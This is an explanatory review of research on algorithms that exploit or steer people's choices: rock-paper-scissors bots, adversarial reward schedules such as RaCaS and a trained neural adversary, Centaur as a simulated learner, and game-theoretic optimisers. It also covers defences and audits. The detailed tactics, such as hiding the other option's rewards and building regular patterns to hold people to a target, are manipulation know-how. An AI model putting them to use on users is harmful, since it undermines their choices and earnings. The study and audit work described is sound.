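Each bot counted what the student had done in earlier rounds, assumed she would do what she had done most often, and played the move that beats it. The simplest bots kept three counts. One of these bots counted how often she upgraded (played the move that beats her last one), repeated her move, or downgraded (played the move that loses to her last one). The most complicated kept 27. One of these counted how often she had played rock, paper or scissors after each of the nine possible pairs of her last two moves.

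| What the bot tracked | Counts | Result over 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade, repeat or downgrade from her own last move | 3 | Students won (17 of 21 finished ahead) |
| The same, measured from the bot's last move | 3 | Students won (22 of 26 finished ahead) |
| Her move after each of her own last moves | 9 | No clear winner |
| Her move after each of the bot's last moves | 9 | Students won |
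| Her change of move after a win, a tie or a loss | 9 | No clear winner |
| Her move after each pair of last moves, hers and the bot's | 27 | Bot won |
| Her move after each pair of her own last two moves | 27 | Bot won (4 of 20 students avoided a loss) |
| Her change of move after each combination of last result and last change | 27 | Bot won (4 of 26 students avoided a loss) |

The average margin ranged from about 50 rounds in the students' favour to about 50 in the bot's, or 0.17 a round either way. The fifth bot should have done well if most people stay after a win and switch after a loss, but students broke even against it.

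In an earlier study, Brockbank and Vul recorded games between pairs of people and calculated that an ideal opponent could have won about 40 to 90 rounds from each of these eight habits. Against live bots, the habits ranked in almost the same order (correlation 0.958), but the bots won much less, and three of them lost. Part of the gap comes from the calculation's idealised assumptions, and the rest probably comes from people reacting to their losses.

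### How students beat the simple bots

A bot with three counts is easy to predict. If a student has repeated her move more often than she has upgraded or downgraded, the first bot in the table always plays the move that beats her last one. After she plays rock, it plays paper, and she can win with scissors. That counts as a downgrade, and the bot's prediction changes only when her downgrades catch up with her repeats. If she has repeated 60 times and downgraded 30 times, she can win 30 rounds in a row before that happens.

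To do this, she only has to notice that the bot keeps playing whatever beats her last move, even if she knows nothing about her own habit. People are good at noticing this. *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) describes another experiment, in which 217 students played against bots that followed a fixed pattern 90 per cent of the time. Students won 59 to 67 per cent of rounds against the four bots whose move depended on one earlier move. They won about 40 per cent against two bots whose pattern changed with the result of the last round, and in the last 100 rounds they reliably beat these bots only after ties. They won 34 per cent, no better than chance, against a bot whose pattern depended on both the last result and its own last change of move.

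*Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), the journal article combining the two experiments, concludes that people notice how their opponent's moves and their own change from one round to the next and adjust their play, but adapt very little to more complicated patterns.

Brockbank also looked at how the students had beaten the simple bots. He measured how regular their moves were using information gain, which is 0 if a student upgrades, repeats and downgrades equally often and about 1.58 bits if she always does the same one. A student who repeats half the time and splits the rest evenly scores 0.085 bits. Students who faced a bot that tracked their reactions to its moves became more regular in how they changed their own moves. Students who faced a bot that tracked changes in their own moves became more regular in how they reacted to the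 bot. Both groups kept habits that their own bot did not track, rather than playing randomly.

Simulations suggest that this can work but is risky. Brockbank had 1,000 simulated players make the same change every round against the bot that tracked reactions to its own moves. About 36 per cent of them gained 0.2 a round, most of the others broke even, and roughly 10 per cent lost every round. For example, a player who always upgrades can end up copying the bot's previous move every round, which the bot predicts perfectly. Brockbank infers that real students used a fixed habit only while it worked. A simple reinforcement learner would do the same, so the students' success doesn't show that they understood the bot. The simulations also don't explain how students beat the other three-count bot, since a fixed reaction to its moves never gained more than 0.01 a round.

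### How much memory this takes

The results suggest that people can control a habit that depends on one earlier event but not one that depends on two. Brockbank and Vul link this to memory, since the bots that won were the ones that needed 27 counts. They also suggest that people might remember such a pattern but be unable to work out a reply to it in time. To tell the two explanations apart, they propose showing the bot's strategy on the screen throughout the game.

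A third possibility is that the complicated bots were harder to predict. A student facing a three-count bot could treat its next move as a fixed reaction to the last one. A 27-count bot's move depends on which of nine situations the game is in, so a student needs more than one observation to beat it. Students who failed to beat these bots might still have been able to break their own habits if told what those habits were.

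Another experiment also counts against the idea that people's moves are patterned simply because they are short of memory. Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive load and mixed strategies*, had 130 students play 100 rounds of a hiding game against a computer while remembering a number, which had one digit in half of the rounds and six in the other half. They found no strong evidence that the longer number made students' moves more patterned, and students earned more while remembering it. But their earnings rose from round to round only with the short number. Spare memory seems to help people learn during a game, but a lack of it doesn't seem to cause their habits.

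In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi propose that to play well against a competitor over many rounds, people must shift from learning which moves are rewarded to forming beliefs about the opponent. They suggest that this shift is demanding and that not everyone makes it. That could explain why a few students held their own against even the most complicated bots.

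### Seeing that a pattern changes, but not which way

In Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, the second experiment tested whether people could exploit a computer that reacted to the result of each round. The 196 online participants knew that they faced a computer, and they played 100 rounds against one of two algorithms:

- The first repeated its move after a win and upgraded after a loss.
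- The second downgraded after a win and repeated its move after a loss.

Each algorithm followed its rule 80 per cent of the time and chose at random after a tie. Neither adapted to the player, so the experiment shows what people can detect but not how they respond to being exploited.

Participants finished ahead of both algorithms, by an average of 4.7 rounds against the first and 19.1 against the second. But a player who always made the best reply would have won 80 per cent of the rounds that followed a win or a loss and finished about 60 rounds ahead.

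Against the second algorithm, participants learned to repeat a winning move, which works because the algorithm repeats its losing one. They did not learn what to do after a loss. If the algorithm wins with paper against rock, it usually plays rock next, so the player should switch to paper, but participants showed no significant preference for any reply. Against the first algorithm, the paper's results and discussion sections are inconsistent about whether participants tended to repeat or change their move after a loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people could tell when an algorithm would repeat a move but had trouble tracking which move it would switch to.

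### Adapting to a program that hunts for patterns

In *Strategic adaptation of humans playing computer algorithms in a repeated constant-sum game* (Spiliopoulos, 2013), people played 100 rounds against each of three algorithms that searched for patterns in their moves. People changed how often they chose each move and how their choices depended on recent rounds. A model that includes pattern recognition described these changes better than experience-weighted attraction (EWA).

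In the working paper that preceded the article, *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games* (Spiliopoulos, 2008), people largely gave up the habit of staying after a win and switching after a loss when an algorithm exploited it. They also randomised better against algorithms that searched for longer patterns.

Brockbank and Vul's students kept losing to the bots with the most counts. This may still be compatible with the second result, because people can randomise better than before but not well enough to stop losing. Spiliopoulos's participants also played three different opponents in turn, which may have helped them notice that a way of playing had stopped working.

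Shachat and Swarthout found that people played much the same way whether the opponent was a person or a learning program. People lost little by sticking to their habits against these programs, so they had little reason to change.

People who adapt to an algorithm do not always escape its influence. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines* (2023), people played against machines in games where both sides could gain or lose together. The people adapted, but the machine's algorithm could still determine which equilibrium they reached.

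### What a player can notice

None of these experiments shows that people knew they were being exploited. Brockbank and Vul say that students recognised it, but they infer this from the scores. They asked students whether they had seen patterns in the opponent's moves, but analysed only the answers about effort and attention, which didn't differ between bots.

The score is a poor sign that a player is being exploited. The students lost an average of 0.12 points a round against the Markov program. At that rate, a player is about 4 points behind after 30 rounds, and luck alone often produces a gap of that size. It takes nearly 200 rounds for the loss to grow to twice the gap that luck typically produces.

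People may get no warning when an algorithm controls their rewards. In the bandit task of Dezfouli and colleagues, volunteers had no opponent's score to compare with their own, and the adversary could steer them for all 100 trials without causing a loss they could notice.

### Defences open to one person

The surest defence against an opponent is a random device, because people randomise badly in their heads, switching too often and avoiding long runs. The device also needs the right odds. In the hiding game that Duffy and colleagues used, the student earned 1 point for escaping with "up", 2 for escaping with "down", and nothing if the computer guessed her choice. If she rolls a die and plays up on 1 to 4 and down on 5 or 6, she averages two thirds of a point whatever the computer does. If she tosses a coin instead, she averages only half a point against a computer that always guesses down.

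A player can also avoid being steered in the bandit task by tossing a coin. The adversary has to place each reward before the toss, so she picks the target about half the time, whatever the schedule. She doesn't earn less either, but only because the rules require 25 rewards per square. An algorithm without such a rule could stop rewarding her. If one option were better, the coin would also make her choose the worse one half the time. In the go/no-go task, every picture has a correct response, so acting at random would only add mistakes.

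A warning seems to help little unless it is specific. The students who lost to the Markov program knew they were playing an AI. Duffy and colleagues told all their participants that some of the computer's strategies were "designed to exploit you", but the participants' moves still followed patterns. The warning's effect is unknown because there was no unwarned group for comparison. More detailed information may work better. Brockbank and Vul cite a study by Neuringer (1986) in which people received repeated feedback on the statistics of their sequences, and eventually their sequences were indistinguishable from a computer's on those statistics.

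A person who knows which option an algorithm is using rewards to steer her towards can pick the other one, or at least ask whether she would have wanted the favoured one anyway. If she knows only that someone is arranging the rewards, she still can't tell which option they favour. The bandit experiment didn't warn any of its participants, so nobody knows how much telling them either fact would have reduced the bias.

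Leaving works against both kinds of algorithm, but people lose more by leaving in some situations than in others. In matching pennies, a player who leaves loses nothing, because she gets 0, the same as she would average by flipping a coin. An investor in the trust game can effectively leave by sending nothing. No trustee can then exploit her, and she keeps her 20 units each round, but she could earn 30 with a fair trustee. The students who refused to cooperate with extortionate programs accepted a similar loss. A person who stops using a service that controls her rewards loses all of them, so leaving is practical only if she has somewhere else to go or the law lets her opt out of the steering and keep using the service.

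### Looking for steering in behaviour logs

If people can't see the steering themselves, someone else might find it in records of their choices. George and colleagues propose a way to do this in a paper listed on the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website for 2026. The listing doesn't show whether it is a main conference paper or a workshop paper, which would usually get lighter review. The two tasks they analyse match two of the three from 2020, whose data are public, but the abstract doesn't include the source of the data or the number of people.

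They fit a recurrent network with only four numbers in its internal state to people's choices. This size did best in all 25 rounds of testing on held-out data, and it makes the network easier to inspect than a larger one. For each kind of event, such as choosing an option and getting nothing, they look for the fixed point, the level of preference that another such event would leave unchanged. This point resembles the level at which expectations settle under a learning rule.

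George and colleagues express preference in log-odds, where 0 means indifference. The fixed point for an unrewarded choice was −0.24 without an adversary and +1.11 with one. If positive numbers mean a preference for the chosen option, people who kept getting nothing would drift toward choosing it 44 per cent of the time without the adversary and 75 per cent of the time with it. They conclude that the adversary changes the whole pattern of a person's reactions, and doesn't just push her from one trial to the next.

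A simpler explanation is that the 2020 adversaries rewarded the target less often once a person had settled on it, so most of the person's unrewarded target choices came when they already strongly preferred it. A network fitted to such data could put the fixed point high even if the person's way of learning had not changed.

George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed points before any manipulation predict how susceptible she is, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36 per cent they class as resistant were close to indifferent at the start. The correlation accounts for about a third of the variation in susceptibility, so many individual predictions would be wrong.

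The negative relationship between the first measurement and susceptibility may also be partly an artefact. If susceptibility means the change from the first measurement to the second, people with an unusually low first value will tend to show a large rise, even if the two measurements are unrelated. With equal spread, two unrelated measurements would give a correlation of −0.71 between the first value and the change, and a slope of −1. The reported slope is −0.86. The abstract doesn't define susceptibility, so this may not apply. A convincing test would be to predict how new people will react before they meet the adversary.

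George and colleagues suggest an audit that fits the network to each user's log and flags anyone whose fixed point has moved outside the normal range. A flag would show that someone's behaviour had changed, but not why. A person who keeps choosing an option after a disappointment may have found that it is usually better. The normal range would therefore need to include users of honest services whose options differ in quality.

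An auditor who can also see the rewards a person missed has a more direct check. Suppose the person chose the target 70 times out of 100 and the other option 30 times, and each option had 25 rewards. If the rewards were timed independently of her choices, she should have found about 30 per cent of the other option's rewards, which is 7 or 8, typically give or take about 2 by luck. If she found only 1 or 2, someone was probably placing them on turns when she was likely to choose the target. She can't run this check herself because she never sees the rewards she missed, and the company that runs the schedule may not want to run it for her.

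## Does steering need an accurate model of the person?

Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary that used a neural network to predict which option a person would not choose next. A simple rule, such as assuming that people repeat a choice that was just rewarded, might predict this nearly as well without any training data.

The main evidence on this question is the Choice Engineering Competition, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in 2019 to find out whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological principles do. Two teams published papers on the results in 2025, one reporting that mathematical models won and the other that a psychological principle did.

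### The static and dynamic tracks

Dan and Loewenstein compare the problem to organising a seminar course. The organiser knows which guest lecturers are the most interesting and has to schedule them over the year so that students keep coming. An organiser who thinks first impressions matter would put the best lecturers at the start. Dan and Loewenstein call this kind of reasoning choice architecture. In choice engineering, the designer writes down a formula for how people choose and searches for the arrangement that shifts the predicted choices the most.

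Entrants designed rewards for the two-option task, with 100 choices and exactly 25 rewards on each side. There were two tracks:

- In the static track, an entry was a complete list of rewards, fixed in advance and identical for everyone who faced it.
- In the dynamic track, an entry was a program that saw each choice and its result before it placed the next trial's rewards.

A program can do anything a list can, so with an accurate model the best program is at least as good as the best list.

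The organisers published the choices of 400 people who had faced various static schedules, so that entrants could tune their models. They then recruited 3,521 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned each one at random to a single algorithm. Participants earned 40 cents, plus a cent for every reward they found. The organisers sent more new participants to the entries that were doing better. About 600 people faced the best static schedule.

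Dan and Loewenstein had already shown in simulations that a lot can depend on the model. Their simulated participant was a Q-learner, and the table shows how often it chose the target under different schedules.

| How the designer chose the schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: the target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% | |
| Optimised for a Q-learner | 64% | 70% |
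| Optimised for a different model, CATIE | 53% | 52% |

The right model beat the rule of thumb by 9 points, and the wrong model did slightly worse than the rule of thumb. Letting the schedule adapt didn't make up for the wrong model, because the adjustments were based on a wrong interpretation of the person's choices.

### Schedules built on Q-learning and CATIE

A designer can build a static schedule from a model by simulating many learners on a candidate list of rewards, measuring how often they choose the target, then changing the list and keeping the changes that raise that rate. The same search works with any model that gives a probability for each choice, so how well the schedule works depends on how well the model matches people.

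Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev designed CATIE, which stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. On each trial, a CATIE learner goes through these tendencies in order, and each of the first three takes effect only with some probability.

1. Trend: if she has just chosen the same option twice and its payoff changed, she may act on the change. She stays if the payoff went up and switches if it went down.
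2. Exploration: she may try an option regardless of its record. Surprising results make this more likely.
3. Inertia: she may simply repeat her last choice.
4. Contingent average: if none of these has settled the matter, she thinks back to earlier moments when the last few trials looked the same as they do now, and picks the option that paid best on average at those moments.

The contingent average is the biggest difference from Q-learning. Suppose the left option gives a reward on every third pick, and a person has just picked it twice without one. If a Q-learner's estimate for left was 0.5 and its learning rate is 0.3, the two unrewarded picks lower the estimate to 0.35 and then to 0.245. The Q-learner is therefore least likely to pick left just when the reward is due. A contingent average favors left, because each time she previously picked it twice without a reward, the third pick was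 rewarded.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), written by the organisers and one of CATIE's designers, reports that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. The best schedule was built on CATIE and significantly outperformed those built on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone, according to *Beyond intuition* (2025), Technion UK's press statement on the study.

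Its bias was about 65 per cent, which follows from the lead over the best static schedule that the other 2025 paper reports for the overall winner, RaCaS.

If people were Q-learners, the schedule optimised for Q-learning should have won easily, as it did in simulation, by 64 per cent to 53 per cent. With real people the order was reversed, which is good evidence that CATIE is closer to how people behave in this task. Dan and Loewenstein had proposed the competition as a test of models that doesn't require deciding how much to penalise complexity. But a schedule's success also depends on how thoroughly its designer searched the possible schedules, so a good model can lose because of a poor search.

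### RaCaS, a rule built on visible patterns

Haran Shani-Narkiss, Baruch Eitam and Oren Amsalem describe the competition's other winner, RaCaS (short for "regularity as carrot and stick"), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. In *Behind RaCaS*, they recount that the idea came from trying static schedules on themselves and their colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team concluded that people enjoy feeling that they have understood a pattern, and that this feeling might keep them choosing an option as effectively as money does.

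RaCaS makes the target pay at regular intervals, which change as the session goes on:

| Trials | The target pays on |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second pick |
| 12–25 | Every third pick |
| 26–40 | Every fourth pick |
| 41–60 | Every fifth pick |
| 61–80 | Every fourth pick |
| 81–100 | Every third pick |

Someone who always chose the target would receive about 27 rewards at these rates, slightly more than the 25 allowed, so the pattern can last for most of the session.

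The algorithm also has rules for people who stray, people who get stuck, and the 25 rewards it must place on the other option.

If a person tries the other option, she usually gets no reward, and the algorithm stops the reward pattern on the target. It restarts the pattern only after she has gone back to choosing the target steadily. If she makes ten picks in a row without a reward, the algorithm switches to an easier version of the pattern to draw her back to the target.

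The algorithm places the other option's rewards on trials when the target will also give a reward. A person who has worked out the pattern is most likely to pick the target on those trials, so she doesn't see the rewards she is missing. The rules require the algorithm to use all 25 of the other option's rewards, so it puts any that are left over in the last trials.

RaCaS contains no fitted model of any person, but it assumes that people like to find a regularity, dislike losing it, and test a hunch by looking for confirmation. For example, a person who thinks that every fourth pick earns a reward will check by making the fourth pick, and seldom by trying the other option at that moment.

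The designers entered two nearly identical versions, and 131 people faced each. The average bias was 69.8 per cent (70.4 for one version and 69.2 for the other), so people picked the target more than twice as often as the alternative. Both versions beat every other entry. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lead over the best static schedule was 3 to 8 percentage points for one version and 2 to 7 for the other. The bias grew during most of the session, as one would expect if people were gradually discovering a pattern.

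The experiment can't show that the pattern caused the effect. RaCaS also rewards the target heavily at the start, hides the other option's rewards and adapts to each person, and any of these could raise the bias without a regular pattern. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people were drawn by predictability, a feeling of control or predicting correctly as a reward in itself, and that risk aversion could also explain the result. A simple test would be a version of RaCaS that gives the same number of rewards at irregular intervals. If it did as well as the original, the designers' explanation would be wrong even though their algorithm works.

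### Why both sides could claim the win

The two tracks explain most of the contradiction. RaCaS beat every other entry in either track, so the CATIE schedule can only have won among the static entries. That schedule was fixed, while RaCaS could adjust to each person's behavior.

Adaptation alone could account for the whole difference. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, letting a schedule adapt raised the bias it produced in a Q-learner from 64 to 70 per cent. With people, RaCaS finished only about 5 points ahead of the CATIE schedule, so its lead isn't evidence that a liking for patterns describes people better than CATIE does. This comparison is rough, because the simulated gain came from a learner that the designers' model described exactly.

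The static track gives a fairer comparison, because nobody could adapt there. The RaCaS team also entered two static schedules designed by intuition. They placed the target's rewards early to make a good first impression. They hid the other option's rewards on trials when they thought people would be reluctant to switch, such as just after a reward, or delayed them until the end. *Behind RaCaS* reports roughly 64 per cent for the better of the two schedules, which was not significantly different from the winner.

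This seems to conflict with the press statement that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed intuition. Both can be true if the statement refers to intuitive schedules in general and the RaCaS team's was the best of them. In that case, the schedule built with a good model beat the best intuitive schedule in the competition by about one point and ordinary ones by more. A designer with no particular talent for the task would then have good reason to use the model.

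The two teams also disagree about what kind of knowledge steering requires. Dan and colleagues conclude that quantitative models are ready for engineering behaviour. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take their result to suggest that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete, and they argue for studying psychological influences, including those that no one can express in a formula.

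These positions are closer than they sound. RaCaS is a precise program that gives a reward on every fourth pick from trial 26 to trial 40. It counts as qualitative only because its designers set the numbers by hand, and they admit that several choices were arbitrary. And CATIE already includes a kind of pattern-seeking. A CATIE learner who can remember her last two trials would notice when the target gives a reward on every third pick, and one who can remember four would notice when it does so on every fifth. CATIE might therefore predict much of RaCaS's success without an added liking for regularity.

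An easy way to check this would be to run RaCaS against simulated CATIE learners. If their bias were near 70 per cent, CATIE's formula would already contain the principle. If it were much lower, RaCaS would be using something about people that CATIE misses. A harder test would be to build a dynamic program from CATIE and compare it with RaCaS on real people. RaCaS beat the other dynamic entries in the competition, but that shows only that it was better than those particular programs.

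### What the steered people lost

Participants were trying to collect as many rewards as possible, so their totals show whether the steering hurt them. People who faced RaCaS found 25.4 rewards on average, which is not significantly different from the 25 expected from tossing a coin on every trial. By that standard the steering didn't leave them worse off, but they also gained nothing from trying to work out the pattern.

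People who faced other algorithms found more rewards than the RaCaS group. Those who split their choices fairly evenly, with a bias between 40 and 60 per cent, found 30.6, and the rest found 28.6. The RaCaS group therefore earned at least three cents less per person, in a session that paid about 65 cents in all.

Within the RaCaS group, people who split their choices evenly found 28 rewards and the rest found 24.6. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues attribute this gap to the rest sticking to a regularity. That probably explains some of it, but the study didn't assign people to be open-minded, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. The competition's rules also contributed to the gap. The algorithm had to place its leftover rewards on the other option in the last trials, so anyone who explored late in the session could find several of them. Without the requirement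 to place 25 rewards on each side, a designer could leave the other option empty, and exploring would only reduce people's earnings.

RaCaS also reduced the most anyone could have earned. When both options pay on the same trial, a person can collect only one of the rewards. If 15 of the other option's rewards fall on trials when the target also pays, even a perfect guesser can collect at most 35 of the 50. Some of the missing income could therefore never have been earned, and choosing the other option on those trials would not have earned a person any more.

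People who stuck with the target also got a distorted view of the two options, because they saw only the results of their own picks. In the RaCaS group, the target received 70 per cent of picks but produced about three quarters of the rewards people found. The other option looked worse than it was, which gave people another reason to avoid it. The gap between the two shares is small because some people found the leftover rewards at the end. An auditor who compared only the totals of found and missed rewards might therefore overlook RaCaS, and would need to check whether the two options tended to give rewards on the same trials.

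### An adversary facing the wrong learner

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries for the bandit task, one for Q-learners and one for people, and then swapped their opponents. The results give another measure of how much the model's accuracy matters. The table shows the bias for each pairing, all in simulation.

| | Against the network imitating Q-learners | Against the network imitating people |
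|---|---|---|
| Adversary built for Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Adversary built for people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Measured from 50 per cent, the adversary built for Q-learners had less than a third of the effect on the model of people that the adversary built for people had. On the model of Q-learners, the adversary built for people had about a fifth of the effect of the one built for Q-learners. Both mismatched adversaries still did better than chance, so some of what they had learned applied to either kind of learner. Hiding the unwanted rewards when the target is popular, for example, would work on almost anybody.

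The adversaries' other tactics depended on specific habits. The adversary built for people, for example, exploited their tendency to alternate between the options, which a Q-learner has no particular reason to share.

These figures probably overstate how much less effective a mismatched adversary would be with real people. The adversary built for people was trained against the same network it faced in this test, so part of its 76.4 per cent came from exploiting that network's mistakes. With volunteers, the figure fell to 70. The adversary built for Q-learners couldn't have learned those mistakes. If its 58.1 per cent held up with volunteers, the gap would shrink from 18 points to 12. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't try the mismatched adversary on people, so the nearest evidence is the competition, in which real participants faced schedules built on different models and the CATIE schedule won.

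A wrong model of the learner does more harm when an adversary is optimised against it. Training pushes the adversary to use every detail of one learner's behaviour, and the fine details are the most likely to differ in another learner. A rule that relies on one broad tendency depends on fewer assumptions. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the crude rule of putting the target's rewards first did a little better than either schedule optimised for the wrong model, though its result, 55 per cent, was still weak.

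### A hand-built rule and a neural network at 70 per cent

RaCaS reached 69.8 per cent with 262 people, and the trained adversary reached 70 per cent with 157. The experiments were alike in most respects. Dezfouli and colleagues took their task and its limit on rewards from the competition, recruited on the same marketplace and paid the same amounts. Both algorithms also adapted to each person. (The 70 per cent in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations is a coincidence, since it describes a Q-learner.)

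Two students with a plausible idea and some informal testing did about as well as an adversary trained against a neural network, so strong steering in this task doesn't require a model fitted to data.

The comparison doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. The groups were separate, and people were not randomly assigned to them. The spread of results in the RaCaS group implies a margin of error of about 2 points for its average, and the adversary group's would be nearly 3 if its volunteers varied as much. One method could easily be 3 points better without the difference showing up in these figures.

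Seventy per cent is not an upper limit, either. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound because they chose several features arbitrarily. They think that other regularities or a better way of placing the rewards might have more effect. The trained adversary scored 6.4 points lower with real people than in simulation, and a more accurate model might recover some of that difference.

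The two algorithms may also have reached the same figure in different ways. Both reward the target often at first, then less often, and both hide the other option's rewards. But they react in opposite ways when someone strays from the target. The trained adversary briefly rewarded the target more often in simulation, while RaCaS stops its pattern until the person returns to it on her own. If each reaction works on different people, an algorithm that could tell which reaction suits a person might do better than either.

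RaCaS also has to predict people. When it places a reward on the other option, it relies on the assumption that someone who has picked the target steadily will pick it again when a reward is due. It doesn't need to estimate a probability for that, because the person's last few choices provide most of the information it needs. Accurate probabilities matter more to a designer who can't see the person's choices as they happen.

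The methods also differ in what they need to work on a new task. RaCaS depends on an insight about one task, in which people repeatedly choose between two options and can discover a pattern in the payments. That pattern wouldn't help cause errors in the go/no-go task or win an investor's trust, so those tasks would need a new idea. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same procedure for all three tasks, with new data each time but no new theory of what attracts people.

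A direct comparison would randomly assign people from one pool to five groups: RaCaS, the trained adversary, a dynamic program built on CATIE, a version of RaCaS with irregular intervals, and rewards at random times. If results varied as much as they did in the RaCaS group, the study would need about 500 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The total of about 2,500 is fewer than the competition recruited.

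## Does steering grow with data and modelling power?

In the two-option task, a hand-written rule did about as well as an adversary trained on the choices of 484 people. Researchers can now fit models to the choices of tens of thousands, which could strengthen steering in three separate ways:

- General accuracy is how well a model predicts people it has no records of.
- Personal knowledge is what the model can use about the particular person it faces.
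- Planning is how well the algorithm picks a sequence of actions, given its predictions.

An algorithm might model people in general very well and still have no data about the person playing, or plan only one move ahead.

### Predicting people in general

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B that was trained further to predict the choices people made in psychology experiments. The data set, Psych-101, contains 160 experiments written out as plain text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, about 124 times as many people as in the data for the bandit-task learner model. The training kept Llama's own parameters fixed and adjusted only a small added set, equal to 0.15 per cent of them. It took about five days on one graphics processor.

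The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. The table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the choices people made, converted from the paper's scores.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
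| A familiar two-stage reward task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A bandit task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. The typical gain was modest, from 57 to 64 per cent, because the older models already predicted fairly well. The gap was large in the three-option task because the specialised model transferred badly to a new setting, and new settings are where a general model should help most.

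A steering algorithm trains against a simulated learner, which must be able to play through a whole session. Binz and colleagues tested something close to this by feeding Centaur's own choices back to it as history. In a two-armed bandit task, Centaur scored 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did.

Much of the published criticism concerns what these predictions mean. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks that Centaur fitted best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models in all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, it still did better in two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues,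 such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate, instead of understanding the task.

Such cues are enough to win at rock-paper-scissors. Steering requires more, because the designer needs to know how a person will react to a reward that the algorithm hasn't placed yet. A model that forecasts mainly from the sequence of past choices could get this wrong. Liu and Ding's results don't show that Centaur forecasts this way, because its predictions were significantly better with the full text than with any of the altered versions.

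*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, make the model behave in wildly implausible ways, a criticism that matters more for steering. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that tests by Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. An adversary trained against Centaur would tend to exploit such errors, and would then lose much of its success with real people because of covariate shift. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) argues that Centaur leads toward a model of behaviour without cognition. A designer who only wants to change behaviour may not care about cognition, provided the model stays accurate under manipulation, which prediction tests on ordinary experiments don't measure.

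*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists newer models trained on wider material, including behavioural science papers (Be.FM), large social surveys (Socrates) and social media (HumanLLM). It also describes GeCCo, which uses a language model to write short, readable programs that model people's choices. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best hand-made models. If that result holds widely, accurate prediction may not need a giant network trained on millions of choices, and designers with limited resources could achieve it too.

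### Where prediction runs out

Even a very large model can't predict a fair coin better than chance, because past tosses contain no information about the next one. It also can't win more than 0.4 points a round on average from a matching-pennies player who chooses heads with probability 0.7 regardless of what came before.

A crude model can sometimes reach the same limit. If it puts the probability of heads at 0.6, it still recommends heads and earns 0.4. More accurate probabilities increase earnings only when they change the recommended move. They help more in the bandit task, where the adversary has to find the safest trials on which to hide a reward.

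An algorithm can sometimes steer choices that it cannot predict. Suppose a person is equally likely to pick A or B at first, but picks A 80 per cent of the time once A has been rewarded. Nobody can predict her first choice, but an algorithm that controls the rewards can reward A whenever she tries it. Her later choices then move toward A and become more predictable. Choosing at random protects her only if the rewards don't change her probabilities, as when she flips a coin.

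### What a planner can take from a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out how much a player who plans ahead, the optimiser, can earn in a long game against a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could earn per round by announcing a strategy first and sticking to it while the other player makes its best reply. This is at least as high as the optimiser's payoff in any equilibrium, and often higher.

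An optimiser that knows the learner's payoffs can get as close to this value as it likes. Deng and colleagues proved that it can't earn more per round in the long run if any of these conditions holds:

- The game is constant-sum, like rock-paper-scissors.
- The learner has only two options.
- The learner has no swap regret. Looking back at all the rounds in which it chose some option, it would have gained almost nothing by choosing any other option in those rounds instead.

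Otherwise the optimiser can sometimes earn more against "mean-based" learners, which nearly always choose the option with the highest total payoff so far. Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. The table adapts the paper's example, with a small payoff set to 0.1 for simplicity. Each cell lists the optimiser's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
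|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimiser plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser gets 2 when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Bottom prefers Middle. An optimiser that commits to a mixture must play Top at least half the time to keep the learner off Middle, and it then gets at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

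Over 1,000 rounds the optimiser can do better by playing Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. In the first half, the learner's total for Left rises to 50, Middle's falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0, so the learner plays Left and the optimiser earns nothing. After the switch, Left's total falls by 1 a round and reaches 0 after 50 rounds. From then on Right has the best total, because Middle's gets back to 0 only at the end. The learner plays Right for the last 450 rounds and the optimiser earns 2 in each, an average of 0.9 a round over the whole game.

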